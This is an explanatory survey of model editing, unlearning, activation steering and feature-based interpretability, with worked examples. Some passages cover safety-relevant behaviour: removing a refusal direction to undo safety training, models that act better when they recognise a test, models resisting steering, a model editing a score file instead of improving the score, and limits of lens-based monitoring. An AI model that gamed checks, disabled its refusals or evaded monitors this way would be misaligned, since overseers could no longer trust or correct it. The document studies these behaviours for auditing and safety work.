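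Real layers have thousands of dimensions and therefore much more room, but even that seems to run out. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) largely reproduced the original results. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 99.3% of cases. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the most the original study tried, and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' general abilities and their tendency to refuse unsafe requests. The method's advantage was uneven on newer model families, partly because its code relies on assumptions about how a model is built.

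Even at 2,000 edits, Llama 3's share of correct answers about similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee does not rule out this drop, because it covers only the sample of old keys. Suresh and Hariharan add that the guarantee also depends on the method having found the right key for the subject.

### Tests closer to real use

The high scores for new answers depend partly on how researchers test them. Many studies of editing use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct beginning of the answer at every step, and ignore anything after the expected length. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with the wrong first name, the test still gives it "Horacio" before checking the surname.

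Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested editing without this help. They collected 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering datasets and edited models to correct their wrong answers. The edited models then wrote complete answers, and another language model judged whether these were right. The table gives the percentage of successful edits in Llama 3, with each edit made to a fresh copy of the model.

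| Method | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0 | 56.0 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 |

WISE and GRACE store new facts in added memory and leave the original weights unchanged. Their scores fell so far mainly because the models gave the right answer and then added false information. A developer might avoid some of these failures by cutting the answer off in time, but users of an ordinary chatbot would see them. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model, the average success rate fell to about 10%.

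*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested whether edited models respond to the meaning of a question. It added negated questions to the usual tests, since a model that has learned who runs a company should not give the same name when asked who does not run it. The paper concludes that most of the apparent success of editing comes from shortcuts that push the model towards the new answer regardless of the rest of the question.

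### Removing knowledge and changing behaviour

Developers may also want to delete something from a model, such as private data or instructions for making a weapon. A changed answer does not prove that the fact is gone, because an edit may override a fact that other layers still contain. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used ROME and similar methods to delete facts from GPT-J, then tried to recover them by reading the activations of intermediate layers or rephrasing the question. The deleted answer was among a limited number of guesses in up to 38% of cases.

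Removed knowledge can also return through further training. Deeb and Roger (2024) applied several removal methods to language models, then fine-tuned the models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others, which nobody could have guessed from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy. The fine-tuning had not taught them these answers, so the information must still have been in the weights.

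Two studies from 2025 got more lasting results by training a new network. Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted knowledge in a model and then trained a fresh network to imitate its outputs, which made the knowledge much harder to restore. O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts about biological threats out of the training data, and their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such texts. Both approaches take far more computation than an edit, and the second requires developers to know what to exclude before they train the model.

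ROME is harder to apply to behaviour than to facts because it takes its key from the last token of a subject, and a habit such as flattery has no subject. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME and other editors to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, and takes the key from the last token of the phrase that describes the action. This works only if the prompt names the action being judged.

A broader change is to remove a whole direction from the weights. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction *r*, of length 1, in the activations of each of 13 open chat models that largely determined whether the model refused harmful requests. They replaced each matrix *W* that adds to the running total with *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W*, so that no layer could add anything along this direction. This simple edit undid much of the models' safety training. They rarely refused harmful requests afterwards, but kept most of their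 other abilities. Researchers can also suppress such a direction by steering.

### Weight editing against fine-tuning and retrieval

ROME and MEMIT are still reasonable choices for editing a single fact in a small open model. In the realistic test, both did better than fine-tuning on Llama 3, although fine-tuning scored slightly higher than ROME on Llama 2 (61.1% against 58.5%). In both cases, developers can expect a large share of the edits to fail when the model has to write the answer itself, so they should test each edit with complete answers.

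The case for editing is weaker when many facts change. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) compared editors with two alternatives on a large set of factual updates. Retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt, did far better than the editors but required more computation for every answer. The other alternative was to keep fine-tuning a small set of added weights and merge the results into the model. This required the same computation per answer as an edited model, and it also consistently beat the more advanced editors once there were many updates.

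Retrieval also makes corrections easier to manage, because a developer can read a stored text and delete it. An edit in the weights is harder to find, although *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME leaves a pattern in the matrix that can reveal the edited layer and the kind of fact. Edits may also fade when developers fine-tune the model again. Anyone who wants domain experts to make permanent corrections in the weights would have to prevent both this fading and the damage from repeated edits.

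## Changing a model's activations while it runs (from 2022)

Steering changes only a model's activations while it runs, so it does no lasting damage to the weights. The usual tool is a steering vector, a list of numbers that extra code adds to the activations at a chosen layer. Two small game-playing networks illustrate the effects of changing activations.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as F4. The model was not given the board or the rules, but its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorised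 games cannot explain this, because another copy, trained without any of the games that open with C5 (a quarter of all possible games), was wrong only 0.02% of the time.

The researchers trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares. Two-layer probes misclassified only 1.7% at the seventh of the model's eight layers, compared with 26.2% in an untrained network.

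To find out whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe read a different board. For example, they could turn a white disc on E6 black. They did this with small steps of the form

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂L(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*,

where *x* stands for the activations at the latest move, *p*(*x*) for the board that the probe reads from them, *B*′ for the board the researchers want, L for the mismatch between the two, and α for the size of the step. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust weights, but here the weights stay fixed.

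A single edit may not last, because later layers also take in information from earlier moves. In one game, the next layer changed the disc back. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the eighth. If the model relies on its internal board, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. In 1,000 test cases, its predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, so these boards could not have appeared in training. The average was still only 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

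Li and colleagues also edited one square at a time to draw a new kind of saliency map, which shows how much each square affects the predicted move. For the model trained on random games, the map highlighted almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. For a model trained on championship games, it also highlighted many other squares, which would be expected if the model had learned some strategy.

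*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes can read the board after all, if they distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white. Researchers can then flip a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding a vector to its activations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found similar board representations in seven language models trained on the game.

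### The agent that ignored the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that another group had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, and was more likely to if the cheese was close to where the two paths split.

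About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. In 11 of them, high values marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these 11 channels with values from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. This suggests that the channels mainly carry the position of the cheese, but also some other information.

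Mini and colleagues then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to 5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the agent's usual route to the corner. They measured the effect with the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the way to a target square, which was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must also track the cheese in some other way.

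They also tried a method that does not require anyone to find the right channels. They ran the network twice with the agent at the start of a maze and calculated

cheese vector = activations with the cheese − activations without it.

At the starting square, subtracting this vector must work, because it leaves exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. At the fork, the agent is in a different place, so the match is no longer exact, but in 100 mazes subtracting the vector still made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese. A vector from one maze could also work in another.

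The researchers made a second vector by extending the maze further towards the top-right corner and again taking the difference.

| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | None on the choice of the cheese | Agent turns towards the cheese much less often |
| Top-right corner | Agent heads for the corner more often | Agent does not avoid the corner |

Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent pursue cheese more, so the vector does not seem to control how strongly the agent pursues cheese. Subtracting the vector seems to remove the cheese from what the network detects. A developer who had tested only subtraction might easily have misdescribed the vector.

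### Making a vector from many examples

Mini and colleagues could remove the cheese and leave the rest of the maze unchanged. It is much harder to remove only the flattery from an answer, so researchers usually average over many examples. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula:

*d* = mean activations with the concept − mean activations without it.

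Researchers often rescale *d* to length 1. While the model runs, their code adds α*d* to the activations *h* at the chosen layer. The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α suppresses the concept.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. Two flattering answers produce (3, 1) and (5, 2), with a mean of (4, 1.5). Two frank answers produce (2, 1) and (4, 1), with a mean of (3, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the means, (1, 0.5). If flattery depends on the first activation and the length of the answer on the second, adding twice the vector raises flattery by 2 and length by 1. Subtracting twice the vector lowers flattery by 2 but also makes the answers shorter.

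This side effect comes from the examples, because one of the flattering answers was also longer. If its activations had been (5, 1), the vector would have been (1, 0) and the answer's length would have stayed the same. A developer could also set the vector's second number to zero, but only after noticing what it does. A real model has thousands of activations per layer, and a behaviour rarely depends on only one of them. Developers will find only the side effects they test for.

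### Vectors for personality traits

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applies this method to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate (make up facts). A language model turns a short description of the trait into pairs of opposed instructions, and the model under study answers the same questions under both. *Steering at the Source* (2026) gives examples for evil, in which one instruction is to show malice and the other is to be ethical and helpful. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of answers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic tested the method on open models including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

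Developers can monitor a trait by measuring how far the activations point in the vector's direction, or suppress the trait by subtracting the vector. Anthropic reports that subtracting it after fine-tuning reversed unwanted personality changes but also made the models less capable. Anthropic had better results when it added the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards, a technique called preventative steering.

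The two-activation example shows how this can work. Suppose the training data reward answers that are more flattering by 2. Without steering, training changes the weights until they produce this increase. If a vector already adds 2, training doesn't push the weights in that direction, and the extra flattery disappears when the developer removes the vector. The finished model needs no extra code. But the vector was also present while the model learned everything else from the data, so it may have affected that learning too. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) therefore measures how often attacks on such models succeed, whether the models comply with unsafe requests, and how coherent and knowledgeable they remain at each steering strength.

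### Concepts that an average can miss

A difference between averages can miss a concept altogether. Suppose an activation is 1 or −1, equally often, when a concept is present, and 0 when it is absent. Its average is 0 in both cases, so the steering vector is zero too.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, handle such cases with recursive feature machines. Researchers first fit a predictor *f* that can follow curves and estimates from the activations whether the concept is present. They then calculate its gradient ∇*f* for each of the *n* examples and combine the gradients into the matrix

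*M* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ) ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ)ᵀ.

They fit the predictor again, giving more weight to differences in the directions that *M* marks as important, and repeat both steps several times. The concept vector is the direction in which *M* is largest. In the example, a predictor that squares the activation is always right. Its slope is 2 when the activation is 1 and −2 when it is −1. These slopes would cancel in an ordinary average, but *M* squares each slope, so both contribute 4 and the method finds the activation.

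Beaglehole and colleagues calculated a vector for every layer from as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept and added the vectors to all layers at once. They could combine concepts, for instance to get dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. A later version by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) covered 512 concepts, including moods and personalities, and found that newer and larger models were easier to steer. MIT News reported its publication in *Science* in February 2026.

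The same vectors can also be used to detect a concept. On one question-and-answer dataset, a detector using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B identified hallucinations with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o, which judged the text. On another dataset, the figures were 68.4% and 66.9%. The detector had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples from the same datasets.

### Replacing a 3 with an 8

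Most steering vectors change something general, such as the tone or topic of an answer. DISCOVER, a method introduced in 2019 to analyse an older type of neural network, allows much narrower edits. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues extended it to large language models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). They gave GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI, the sum −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14. When they edited its activations to replace the 3 with an 8, the model answered −34, the value of −2 + 8 × −4, although the prompt still contained a 3.

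An edit of this kind must specify which number to replace. If a model represented a sentence by adding up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same. DISCOVER assumes that the network combines each item, called a filler, with its position, called a role. In a simple version, the letters A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and each position has its own coordinate, so CA is (3, 1). To turn CA into BA, we subtract "C in first position", which is (3, 0), and add "B in first position", which is (2, 0). The result is (2, 1). For the sum, the edit is

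new activations = old activations − "3 as the second number" + "8 as the second number".

Real networks do not keep positions in separate coordinates. McCoy and colleagues therefore train an equation to reproduce the network's activations as closely as possible:

*W*(Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*.

Here *f*ᵢ is the vector for a filler and *r*ᵢ is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and *W* and *b* fit the result to the network. When the researchers replaced GPT-OSS's activations for the input with the output of this equation, the model's accuracy changed by at most 2.36 percentage points on each of six tasks from arithmetic, logic, programming and language.

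Replacing a number in a sum worked in 97.8% of cases, and the 31 kinds of edit had an average success rate of 90.3%. The answer −34 is also some evidence that the edit was specific, because the model could reach it only if the −2, the −4 and the order of operations were left intact. Other edits moved an item to a new position. For example, an edit could make the model respond to "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were polite. This worked in 98.0% of cases for adjectives and 89.2% for longer phrases such as "near the doctor".

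Editing the activations of an item's own token was usually enough to replace the item, but moving it also required editing the activations of other tokens. The sentence's structure therefore seems to be spread more widely through the model.

DISCOVER needs people to specify the possible roles in advance, which is easy for short sums and template sentences but hard for ordinary conversation. The edits also change the model's representation of its input, but not how it calculates. If a model wrongly did the addition first, it would answer −4 to the original sum and −24 after the edit. The edit would expose the mistake but not repair it, and typing an 8 into the prompt would expose it just as well. According to Techno-Science, the researchers now want to find out whether the method can help explain models' errors.

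### Vectors that work backwards on some inputs

A steering vector can increase a behaviour on average but reduce it on many inputs. If it raises a score by 2 on 60 questions and lowers it by 1 on 40, the average rises by 0.8. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that for many behaviours with highly variable results, almost half of the inputs moved in the wrong direction. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), the share was between 29% and 43%, depending on the type of prompt used to make the vector.

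One reason is that these tests often use multiple-choice questions, and models can favour an answer such as "A" or "Yes". The vector may then affect this preference as well as the behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that this happened even when the training examples were balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in Llama 2 also tended to be hard to steer in Qwen, so the problem seems to lie more in the behaviour or its examples than in the model.

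The 2025 study found that steering vectors worked more reliably when the differences within each pair of examples pointed in similar directions. Developers can check this before they steer a model. If one pair differs by (1, 2) and another by (1, −2), the average difference is (1, 0), which does not closely resemble either.

A stronger vector also strengthens the side effects and the reversals, so it does not solve the problem. At high strength, it pushes the activations outside the range that later layers received in training, and the model may repeat itself or write nonsense. The useful strength varies with the concept and the model, so developers usually have to find it by trial and error.

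### Steering compared with a plain instruction

*AxBench* (2025) compares methods of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. A language model gives each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. Telling the model to include the concept worked best, and fine-tuning came second. Both beat the steering methods in the comparison, including those that used features from sparse autoencoders.

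Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this result was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, steering came close to the benchmark's results for a light form of fine-tuning. This does not show that steering beats a good prompt.

A prompt is the better first choice for getting a model to mention a topic or adopt a tone, and it is also easier to read and delete. Steering is more useful when an instruction might not work. For example, if a model has detected signs that it is being tested, telling it otherwise in a prompt may have little effect.

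### Models that notice or counteract steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics while the models answered questions. In 3.8% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B wrote something like "wait, that's not right", started again and returned to the question, even though the steering was still active. Smaller models did this less often. Switching off 26 features connected with this behaviour reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, so other parts of the model must also contribute. Such resistance could protect a model from an attacker who can alter its activations, but it could also undo a developer's correction.

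Models can also learn to report that someone is steering them. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes fine-tuning seven models with 7 to 70 billion weights to do this. The models detected steering towards concepts that were not in their training in up to 95.5% of cases, and never reported steering when there was none. But they did not become better at resisting it, and on a set of factual questions, steering affected them by 4 to 25 percentage points more than before.

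Some models can notice when a concept has been added to their activations, even without special training. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the added concept in about 20% of trials, at the best layer and strength. The model usually missed concepts added at lower strengths, and higher strengths could make it hallucinate or become incoherent.

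### Steering in safety audits

Developers test a model's behaviour before release, but a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would with real users. Auditors can try to suppress the model's representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. They might make a vector from prompts that describe tests and prompts that describe ordinary use, then subtract it from the model's activations during the audit.

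Hua and colleagues (2025) tried this on a model they had trained themselves, so they knew the right result. They had trained it to add type hints (notes about the kind of data a program expects) to its Python code mainly when it appeared to be in a test. With steering, the model wrote code as it would for ordinary users, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The researchers had made the vector from the model before this training, so they did not need examples of the hidden behaviour.

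Anthropic used the technique in its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often said that it seemed to be in a test. When the researchers suppressed representations connected with being tested, misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common in some of the tests. One explanation is that the model had been behaving well because it recognised the tests. But the vectors may also have weakened other things, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests, just as the flattery vector changed the length of the answers.

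Auditors can partly separate these explanations by repeating the test with random vectors of the same length. If the random vectors cause as much bad behaviour, the original result may reflect general damage to the model. Random vectors will not reveal a side effect specific to the test vector, so auditors also need to check directly whether steering changes refusals in conversations that do not look like tests. If a model can detect steering, the steering itself could be a sign that it is in a test, because ordinary users of a chatbot cannot alter its activations.

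## Breaking activations into features and tracing circuits (from 2023)

A steering vector can change more than its makers intended, as when the flattery vector also affected the length of answers. Since 2023, researchers have tried to split a model's activations into many features that people can read and change one at a time. They also trace how features in one layer affect features in later layers, which gives a partial diagram of how the model arrived at an answer.

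### Why one neuron responds to several concepts

A neuron (a single unit with one activation) often takes part in several unrelated computations, as *J-Space* (2026) explains, so it can't be assumed to stand for one concept. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap.

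Two neurons can represent three concepts, for example with the directions (1, 0) for the Golden Gate Bridge, (−0.5, 0.87) for football and (−0.5, −0.87) for Latin. Later layers can read a concept by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the concept's direction and adding up the results.

| Text about | Activations | Bridge reading | Football reading | Latin reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
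| The bridge | (2, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Football | (−1, 1.73) | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Latin | (−1, −1.73) | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| The bridge and football | (1, 1.73) | 1 | 1 | −2 |

If later layers ignore negative readings, they recover the right concept in the first three rows. In the last row, they recover both concepts, but at only half strength. The arrangement therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. Neither neuron can be interpreted on its own, since the first one reads −1 for both football and Latin.

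### Separating the concepts with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such directions from a large number of recorded activations. It writes the activations *x* as

*x* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *v*ᵢ + *b* + ε(*x*).

Each *v*ᵢ is the direction of one feature, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly that feature is active, *b* is a constant and ε(*x*) is the error, the part that the features do not reproduce. Training minimises

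‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*),

where *x̂* is the reconstruction without the error. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which can't be negative, and so favours explanations that use only a few.

The bridge text's activations, (2, 0), equal 2 × bridge. They also equal 3 × bridge + 1 × football + 1 × Latin, because the three directions add up to zero. Both reconstructions are exact, but their total strengths are 2 and 5, so the first has a lower penalty and training pushes towards it. The penalty also introduces an error: with λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the bridge feature has a strength of 1.95, which is 0.05 below the exact value.

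To find out what a feature stands for, people look at the texts that activate it most strongly. They can then set it to a chosen strength *c* while the model runs:

*x*′ = *x* + (*c* − *f*ᵢ(*x*)) *v*ᵢ.

If we ignore the small error, setting the bridge feature to zero turns (2, 0) into (0, 0), and setting it to 10 gives (10, 0).

In May 2024, Anthropic publicly demonstrated the effect of turning up a feature. It had extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. According to UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), they covered subjects from cities and chemical elements to function calls in code, and many worked across languages and images. One responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a version of the model with this feature turned up, which was online for 24 hours. When someone asked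 how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

Anthropic calls this a precise, surgical change to the model's activations. It altered one feature, but it affected the answers to most questions. One reason may be that a very strong feature can prevent later layers from reading other features whose directions overlap with it. In the two-neuron example, setting the bridge feature to 10 in the football text changes the activations to (9, 1.73) and lowers the football reading from 2 to −3.

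### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used features to repair a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses. Its input was the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, on biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could label every example correctly by learning gender.

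Their method, SHIFT, works as follows:

1. They estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's output and keep those with the largest effects. These features form the circuit.
2. A person looks at what activates each feature and judges whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. They set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If they wish, they retrain the classifier on the same biographies with those features still at zero.

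The effect of a feature is the change in the output *m* when the feature is set to zero, *m*(*x* with *f*ᵢ = 0) − *m*(*x*). Testing thousands of features one by one would be slow, so the simplest method estimates each effect as −*f*ᵢ × ∂*m*/∂*f*ᵢ. A single backward pass gives all the gradients. Marks and colleagues used a slower variant that averages gradients over ten steps, because the simple estimate was too low in the earliest layers.

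Suppose the score for "nurse" is 2 × (feature for "she") + 1 × (feature for hospitals), and the classifier answers "nurse" if the score is above 2. A female nurse with 1.5 on the "she" feature and 1 on the hospital feature scores 4. A male nurse has 0 and 1, so he scores 1 and the classifier calls him a professor. For the female nurse, the estimated effects of removing each feature are −3 and −1, which puts "she" at the top of the list. A person reading the list would remove "she" and keep hospitals. Both nurses then score 1, so the classifier gets both wrong. Retraining can lower the threshold, but it can't bring gender back through the "she" feature, because that feature stays at zero.

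The researchers tested the real classifier on balanced data, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The table gives percentages. The gender column shows the classifier's accuracy when its answers are scored against the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50 would be ideal.

| Method | Profession correct | Matches gender | Profession correct in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
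| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Probe limited to named concepts | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Neurons removed with the help of balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Features removed with the help of balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with retraining performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any. It also did much better than removing neurons, even though the researchers had used balanced data to choose the neurons. A person's interpretation of the features therefore provided information that was missing from the training set.

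This is the same kind of repair as withdrawing one of MYCIN's rules, except that the person has to infer what each feature means. The case was also easy because Pythia-70M is tiny, the task had two answers, and gender is a familiar concept that a reader can recognise.

### Tracing a two-step answer

Marks and colleagues also traced connections between features. After "The athlete that the managers like", Pythia-70M has to predict a verb that agrees with "athlete", not "managers". Some features in the circuit detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the end of the inserted clause, and together they carried the subject's number forward to the verb.

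To measure how much of the behaviour a circuit *C* explains, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values and calculated

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m*(*M*) is the full model's result and *m*(∅) is the result with everything averaged. Across four such grammar tasks, fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the performance, compared with about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. But the circuit that they labelled by hand for the athlete sentence had 86 parts and a faithfulness of only 0.21. A diagram small enough for a person to check can leave out most of the computation.

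Anthropic applied a related method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's MLPs with a dictionary of features trained to imitate them. They then kept the attention patterns fixed for one prompt and calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one. The result is an attribution graph, with features as nodes and contributions as arrows.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and from there to features that favour the answer "Austin". Features for "capital" joined this path. A weaker path also led directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

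The researchers then tested the graph on the original model by suppressing the Texas features and adding California features recorded from a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". It answered "Constantinople" when they added features for the Byzantine Empire instead. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce these answers, so the model must use the intermediate place to look up the capital.

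A graph describes one prompt, and the dictionary only approximates the MLPs. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word instead of another. The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Unspoken words and the Jacobian lens

Training a dictionary of features takes a lot of compute, and someone then has to interpret the features. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) avoids both steps with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens calculates the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later in the text.

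It improves on an older method, the logit lens, which takes activations from a middle layer and sends them straight to the model's last step, where activations become scores for tokens. The logit lens often produces nonsense in earlier layers because these represent concepts in different directions. The Jacobian lens first applies a matrix that corrects for the difference:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, position *t*),

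lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J*ₗ *h*)).

The first line measures how a small change to the activations *h* at one position affects the final activations there and at later positions *t*′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this effect over a thousand ordinary texts. In the second line, *W*ᵤ is the model's own matrix for turning activations into token scores, norm rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

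The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. Suppose increasing an activation raises the score of "France" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another, while the score of "cheese" rises by 4 in the first text and falls by 4 in the second. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens connects this activation with "France" only.

*J-Space* tried both lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers it examined, the logit lens gave possible next words such as "been" and "not". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, followed by "legs" and "claws".

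At any moment, only a few of these word directions are strongly active. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding together a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive strengths. The part of the activations inside the J-space accounts for no more than a tenth of their variance, but it has a large effect on some answers. The researchers split the representation of an unspoken intermediate step, such as "China", into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part for that of another concept redirected the answer in 61% of 90 two-step questions, while swapping the rest did so in 28%.

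### Swapping France for China

To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how strongly the activations point in each concept's direction and exchange the two strengths, leaving everything else unchanged. If France has a strength of 5 and China has 1, the swap gives France 1 and China 5. A swap at double strength changes each by 8 instead of 4, giving France −3 and China 9.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) applied the same France-to-China swap to prompts about France's capital, language, continent and currency. Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". All four answers changed because different parts of the network read the country from the same place. A ROME edit, by contrast, often fails to carry over to related questions like these.

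This example is one of the more successful ones. Gurnee and colleagues tested four kinds of concept (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions each and 12 swaps per question. The intended answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or about 40%, and in 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. They failed most often when the original concept was only weakly active in the lens before the swap, possibly because the model represented it in some other form.

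A swap may also change only some uses of a concept. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal representation of Spanish for that of French. When asked, Claude named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Someone who tested this intervention only by asking questions would wrongly conclude that it had changed the language the model was using.

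The lens can also help explain a suspicious action. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. Anthropic reports that the lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false values. This is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish the model's intention.

Most of the lens's known limits come from its dependence on single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. A list of words also doesn't show how they relate, such as who is threatening whom. Gurnee and colleagues found that readings from roughly the first third of the model are noisy and that some readings elsewhere make no sense to them. They warn against relying on the lens alone to monitor a model, because bad behaviour that training has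 made automatic might bypass the J-space, as writing Spanish did.

### Repeating the experiments on open models

Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, who leads research on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to comment. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he reports that his group reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 texts to calculate the lens. The group's experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model was weaker or the setup had mistakes.

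The group's results for two-step questions were ambiguous. Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. If the directions for France and Paris are similar, swapping France might work only because it also swaps part of Paris. Gurnee and colleagues had tested this possibility on Claude and found that swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which is evidence that Claude does use the intermediate step. Nanda finds this convincing for Claude and suspects that the questions his group used for Qwen were too easy.

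In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) repeated eleven kinds of experiment on the same Qwen model. Swaps like France-to-China succeeded in 42% of trials, close to Anthropic's 40%. But Qwen never named an injected concept when asked, whereas Claude did in most trials.

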